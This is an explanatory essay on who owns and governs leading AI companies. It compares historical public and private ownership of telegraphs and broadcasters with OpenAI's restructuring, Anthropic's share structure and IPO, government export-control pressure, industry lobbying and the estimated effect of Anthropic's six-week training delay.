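Four countries are too few to separate the effect of broadcasting from the effects of schools, inequality or interest in politics, and Curran and colleagues concluded that wider social conditions mattered more than how a country organised its media. Stuart Soroka and colleagues partly avoided this problem in *Auntie Knows Best?* (2013) by comparing similar people within the same country. Those who followed public broadcasters' news generally knew more about current affairs than those who followed commercial news. The effect varied between countries with how independent each broadcaster was and how much of its money came from the public.

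### Outcomes that ownership changed

| Outcome | Difference between public and private ownership |
|---|---|
| Price and use of telegrams | Cheaper and more widely used under the British Post Office |
| Who gained from the telegraph | Customers, staff and newspapers in Britain; shareholders and favoured newspapers in the United States |
| Spread of the telephone | Slower under state monopolies, though competition also mattered |
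| Knowledge of public affairs | Probably somewhat greater with independent public broadcasting |
| A single dominant network | Little difference, since both kinds of owner favoured one |
| Organised political pressure | Present under both, but from different groups |
| Labour disputes | Present under both |

Political pressure is the least obvious of these. Western Union's lobbyists protected its profits in Congress. In Britain the pressure came from Post Office employees, who could vote for the politicians who set their pay. According to Meyer, before the January 1906 election they persuaded nearly 450 of the 670 winning candidates to promise an inquiry into postal wages. In 1902 a minister had complained that members of Parliament intervened in individual cases so often that top officials spent a third of their time on petty matters of discipline and administration.

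Janson and Yoo conclude that government operation works best when the technology is stable, the risks are clear, and the service needs little new investment. The British record fits this conclusion well. The Post Office ran an established telegraph for a wide public, then held back a telephone industry that was changing fast. AI is changing faster than either technology did and needs far more investment, which is a strong reason to expect trouble if a government takes over the leading companies.

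### Thierer's case against government control

Adam Thierer's June 2026 essay for the R Street Institute applies this kind of argument to AI, including the proposal for the public to own half of the largest companies. Nobody knows in advance which models or uses will succeed, so Thierer wants many firms to try different ideas and customers to choose among them. When the government owns part of a company, officials have to decide which technical approaches and uses to support. They also have a reason to protect that company from newcomers, and its managers learn to please politicians.

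Thierer's best evidence on regulators comes from the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote that a commission responsible for an industry faces "never completely escapable pressure to protect the health of the companies it regulates". Kahn later ran the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American air fares and routes. He decided that the board served the airlines so thoroughly that the government should abolish it, and he helped to do so. Kahn was a Democrat working for a Democratic president, so it is hard to dismiss his view as hostility to government.

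The argument about speech is stronger still, because AI increasingly supplies the information people use to form opinions. Thierer points out that the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission has threatened broadcasters' licences over their reporting on the Iran war and over jokes about the president. The administration has also used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant. An official with similar power over an AI company could press it to change its models' answers about an election or a war, and the public might never find out. A private company can at least sue the government, which government-appointed managers are unlikely to do.

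The best reply is that the airlines and broadcasters in his examples were private companies, so industry can capture regulators and officials can threaten licences under private ownership too. The BBC was still a private company during the general strike of 1926, when it kept the leader of the Labour Party off the air because the government objected. It depended on the government for its licence, and that dependence mattered more than who held its shares. Thierer recommends general regulation and broad taxes instead of public ownership, but Kahn's warning applies to regulators as well.

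Private control has not guaranteed free expression either, as Western Union's alliance with the Associated Press showed. Supporters of public ownership can also cite public broadcasters that inform people well when they have secure funding and independence from ministers. An AI company whose public shareholders answered to a president would have secure funding and independence only if the law provided them.

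The history of the telephone supports Thierer's warning about how state monopolies affect innovation, but it gives less support to private ownership in itself. American telephones spread quickly when companies competed for customers, and much more slowly when one private company held the patents. If a single firm comes to dominate AI, keeping it private will not preserve the experimentation he values. A publicly funded model that competed with private ones would avoid his objection to monopoly, though its managers would still need protection from the officials who funded it.

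## How far AI's ownership and rules are already settled

As of December 2026, private companies own nearly all the leading AI models, and one of the largest has just sold shares to the public. Their ownership is becoming harder to change. It is much less clear who will keep the profits. The American government also rewrote its approach to AI twice in one month this summer.

### What OpenAI kept and what it changed

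OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 its leaders had decided that their mission would cost billions of dollars, so they set up what OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company, which could take investors' money. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Everything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake, and those directors could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

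OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The board had acted within its legal powers, but it could not run the company without employees.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and completed a different restructuring on 28 October 2025. The table compares the 2019 promises with the new arrangement, as described in OpenAI's *Our structure*.

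| | 2019 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The nonprofit's board governs the company | The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can replace them |
| Investors' returns | Capped, at 100 times for the first investors | Unlimited |
| Nonprofit's share | Everything above the caps | 26% of the stock, and more if the share price has risen over tenfold after 15 years |
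| Other owners | Early investors and staff | Microsoft about 27%, staff and other investors 47% |

The nonprofit Foundation still controls the company, but profits are no longer capped. The Foundation's control is weaker than it looks because all but one of its directors also joined the company's board, so most of them supervise themselves.

How much the nonprofit lost depends on how well OpenAI does. Suppose that the caps had added up to $1 trillion. Under the 2019 rules, the nonprofit would get nothing from the first $1 trillion of returns and everything after that. Now it gets 26% from the start. If total returns are V trillion dollars, the old rules are better for the nonprofit when

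V − 1 > 0.26V

which is true once V passes about 1.35. With returns of $1 trillion, the nonprofit is $260 billion better off under the new rules. With returns of $5 trillion, it gets $1.3 trillion instead of $4 trillion, though the extra shares it may receive after 15 years would make up some of the difference. The $1 trillion is invented, but any cap gives the same pattern. The nonprofit loses most if AI creates enormous wealth, which is the outcome the caps were meant for. In 2019 OpenAI expected success to bring "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and staff.

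Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares. Microsoft also gave up part of its claim. It had invested more than $13 billion and reportedly had a claim to about 49% of the profits, but it took a 27% stake in the restructure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*.

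Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued to undo the conversion. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). The verdict removed one of the few ways to reverse the conversion without settling whether OpenAI had broken its founding promise. Three weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had taken the first formal step towards selling shares to the public.

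The state attorneys general had more effect than Musk because they acted before the conversion was complete. Nobody had yet bought stock on the new terms, so OpenAI could change the plan without taking anything from anyone.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, divided control differently. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it had to file before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of stock:

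| Class | Holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One per share |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters |
| F | The seven founders, through a single share | 50.1% of the total on general matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | Almost none |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |

Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial interest in the company, and Class T stock earns nothing. This avoids a conflict of interest that OpenAI's Foundation faces, since its wealth grows when OpenAI's shares rise. But it also leaves the trust with no profits to distribute. Anthropic is separately putting 5% of its shares into a fund for public benefit, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

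The founders have just over half of the general votes, so public shareholders cannot outvote them even if all the public shareholders vote together. The founders plan to give away 80% of their equity, a portion worth $112 billion at the offering price by Inquisitr's figures. Their full holding was therefore worth $140 billion, or roughly a tenth of the company.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay. They can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and the trust would take charge only after several founders had left. Mowshowitz also thinks the trustees seem better suited to ordinary good governance than to AI safety. The Rust brothers' foundation never received its stock, so Anthropic's trust has got further than theirs. The trust would face a harder test if its directors had to stop a very profitable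 product against the founders' and employees' wishes.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company and its existing shareholders raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous offering. Anthropic was worth $1.27 trillion at the end of that day, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). Its roughly 5,300 employees have also become a powerful interest group, since nearly all of them are now millionaires on paper.

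The sale makes public ownership more expensive. Buying half of Anthropic at that closing price would cost a government about $635 billion, and some of the sellers would be pension funds and ordinary savers. Senator Sanders's proposed tax would take the shares without paying for them, including from those savers.

### Revenue, suppliers and investors

Benjamin Todd counted $100 billion a year in revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by July, but the companies spend much of it. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion from July to September, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%, or about $1.8 billion. The company also reported a loss of some $80 billion. Most of that was an accounting effect, because Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares and had to revalue them as its stock rose.

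Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers are a greater risk. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz puts all the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The larger figure is about twelve years of revenue at the summer's rate. Anthropic must therefore keep growing very fast or persuade its suppliers to change the terms.

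Those suppliers have fewer competitors than the AI companies do. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, for Nvidia and for its rivals. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had more than 60% of the market for renting cloud computers in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group. Microsoft also owns about a quarter of OpenAI, while Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, rent computers to it and sell models that compete with its own. If a newcomer replaced OpenAI or Anthropic, it would probably rent from the same three companies. AI companies can therefore compete hard with each other while their suppliers keep a steady share of the money.

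Investors can withdraw from AI, and in the autumn they became more doubtful about AI shares in general, though not about every AI company. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% to about 12% below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. 24/7 Wall St. calculated that shares in chip companies lost a quarter of their value over October and November. Anthropic still completed its record sale during this period, on a day when American indexes hit seven-month lows, as Stan (2026) notes in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

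A longer fall could change who owns AI, because the leading companies still depend on outside money. Emarketer's Nate Elliott told O'Brien that OpenAI has few other places to find the capital it needs. A company that could not pay for its computers might have to sell itself to the firm that supplies them, which would make ownership more concentrated. It might also ask the government for a rescue, and the government can demand shares in return. Adam Tooze thinks this dependence on outside money is the biggest difference between AI and the Manhattan Project.

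### Cheap models and Chinese competitors

In June 2026, OpenAI was still losing its early lead. Elliott thought at the time that Google and Anthropic were gaining ground among consumers as well as businesses.

The leading AI companies are also close together. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run them.

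This limits what the leaders can charge. If a free model can do everything the best model could do nine months ago, a business that needs only those abilities will pay an American company little more than the cost of running the free one. The leaders can charge high prices only for work that became possible in the last nine months, and they must keep improving their models to have anything new to sell. If the gap grew to three years, they could charge high prices for far more of their customers' work.

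Large American companies also compete on price. In November the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Meta's Muse Ember at 36 on its index of model abilities, against 44 for Meta's larger Muse Wonder, and found that Ember cost about a fiftieth as much per task as Wonder. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Cheap models like Ember are good for customers, but Meta already had billions of users and its own data centres, so its success is weak evidence about a new company's chances.

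Chinese competition may also depend on the American lead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slower progress in the United States would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. If so, open-weight models can keep the leaders from taking all the profits, but the companies that make them would have trouble taking the lead.

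AI companies are harder to copy than Eli Whitney's cotton gin, because a local mechanic could build a gin but not a data centre. But revenue, market shares and prices have changed so much since 2023 that a forecast of who will keep the profits would be little better than a guess.

### Licensing in practice

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable AI models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, using export controls, which limit the technology that Americans can supply to foreigners. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

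*The Many Open Questions*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. The argument is persuasive, because a company that has watched a competitor lose its best products for 19 days has good reason to get officials' agreement before it releases anything, even if no law requires it.

In this episode, officials used existing powers to stop sales of two leading AI products, without waiting for Congress. This is strong evidence that AI companies have not become too powerful for the government to control.

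The administration's framework is weaker evidence that the United States has settled rules for AI. Companies that wanted to build nuclear power stations after 1954 applied for a licence under a published law. AI companies have no such law, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether officials treat a friendly company more gently than a hostile one. The next president could also drop the framework, since it depends on an executive order and on how officials choose to use export controls.

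### Lobbying over federal and state law

The industry has tried to limit state laws, with mixed results. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, without federal rules to replace the state ones. Many technology companies and investors supported the proposal, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman then helped start a political fund, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which gave these companies part of what they wanted.

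However, AI companies do not all want the same rules. Amodei campaigned against the ten-year ban, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation. Western Union had no rival of similar size that lobbied for the other side.

A company can also capture rules by helping to write them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow down.

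The details of Amodei's proposals allow a partial check on this suspicion. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggests a federal law based on five principles:

- risk assessments
- outside testing and audits
- independent evaluators inside each company, with roughly the access of an employee
- a speed limit on using AI to improve AI
- measures to pace progress at the frontier

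A large company can afford assessments and audits more easily than a small one, so those duties could protect the leaders. The speed limit would work against them, because it would apply to models significantly more capable than earlier ones, and a company far behind would have no such models.

Amodei also declines two protections that established companies often seek. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him saying that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not shield a company from lawsuits. This counts against the view that the proposal is mainly an attempt to escape regulation. But Congress has not passed the proposal, and other companies will have a chance to add such protections before it does.

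### What a six-week delay can change

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support international work on ways to control the pace of AI development. Straus's objection to the Rust brothers' leases was based on the same pressure.

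On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had slowed down slightly on its own. It had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. More than 100 employees moved to safety work, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

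The AI Futures Project, which makes detailed forecasts of AI progress, estimated the effect of these steps. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence.

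| Measure | Lifland's estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days | – |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait (60–90 days for Lifland) | 2 months; 3.5–5 months | 126 days to superintelligence |

The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Its staff can test new methods on smaller models, so the large model will start later but with a better design. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to each new model and slows the research itself. Gould and Bostock explain that even then, researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

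Competition also limits how much time one company can gain by delaying. Suppose Anthropic is on course to reach a dangerous capability before any rival. If it alone delays, the world gains the length of the delay or of Anthropic's lead, whichever is shorter. If the lead is ten days, a delay of six weeks or a year gains only ten days. If Anthropic is not in the lead, its delay gains nothing.

Both sets of estimates come from the same model of how AI will speed up AI research, so they aren't independent evidence. Lifland thinks the figure of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low, but doubling or tripling it would still leave a delay of only about a week. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait so inadequate that he is almost speechless. If, as he supposes, six more generations of models separate today's AI from extremely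 dangerous systems, the waits would total 84 days.

Counting days leaves out some of what Anthropic gained from the delay. If better security stops someone from stealing a model's weights, the benefit could be much greater than a few days. Anthropic may also influence other companies. Amodei thinks good practices spread because talented recruits choose the company that has them and tell its competitors why. Some evidence fits this. After Anthropic agreed in September to admit independent evaluators, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps for the whole industry, according to Amodei. Karpf reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. But the employees' statement had already put the subject on the agenda, so Anthropic does not deserve all the credit.

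The delay doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic much with its new shareholders. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, relays a Reuters report that the shares had fallen below their $83 offering price the week before but rose about 8%, to $98.85, on the morning of the announcement. One morning's trading is poor evidence, and a delay of 2 to 3 days in the arrival of new capabilities gives investors little to fear. A longer delay would better test their reaction. As Mowshowitz reads the share filing, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to improve AI, the activity that Amodei's speed limit would slow.

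A single company that adopts a rule can show that it is workable, and can support it in Congress without being accused of hypocrisy. But it has very little power over the timetable. Lifland believes that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

### Signs that the early period is closing

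Ownership, profits and rules can settle separately, so no single event will mark the end of the early period. The table lists changes that an outsider could observe.

| | Closing | Staying open |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Leading AI companies merge with each other or with their cloud suppliers | A company founded after 2025 builds one of the best models |
| Control within companies | OpenAI's Foundation or Anthropic's trust gives up its power over the board | Either body overrules managers on an important product, and the decision holds |
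| Profits | Open-weight models fall two or more years behind | The gap stays under a year, and prices for older abilities keep falling |
| Rules | Congress bars states from regulating AI, with weak federal rules in return | Congress passes minimum standards that states can exceed |
| Government power | Companies win exemptions from the release framework in private | The administration publishes its standards and applies them to every company |

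A merger is one of the easier signs to read, because it is public and hard to undo. A fall in the price of AI is more ambiguous, because it could come from healthy competition or from a rich company selling below cost to drive out poorer ones. It would matter whether prices rose again after the competitors had gone. A federal law might settle some questions for decades and still be better than the present secrecy.

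Two events may soon test how settled AI's ownership and rules are. Anthropic plans to begin its postponed training run in January. If its safety work is not ready by then, its directors will have to delay longer or depart from the standard they announced in November, with public shareholders watching for the first time. OpenAI has not decided when to sell its shares. Before new investors buy stock on the present terms, officials can still ask for changes to its structure, as the attorneys general of California and Delaware did in 2025.
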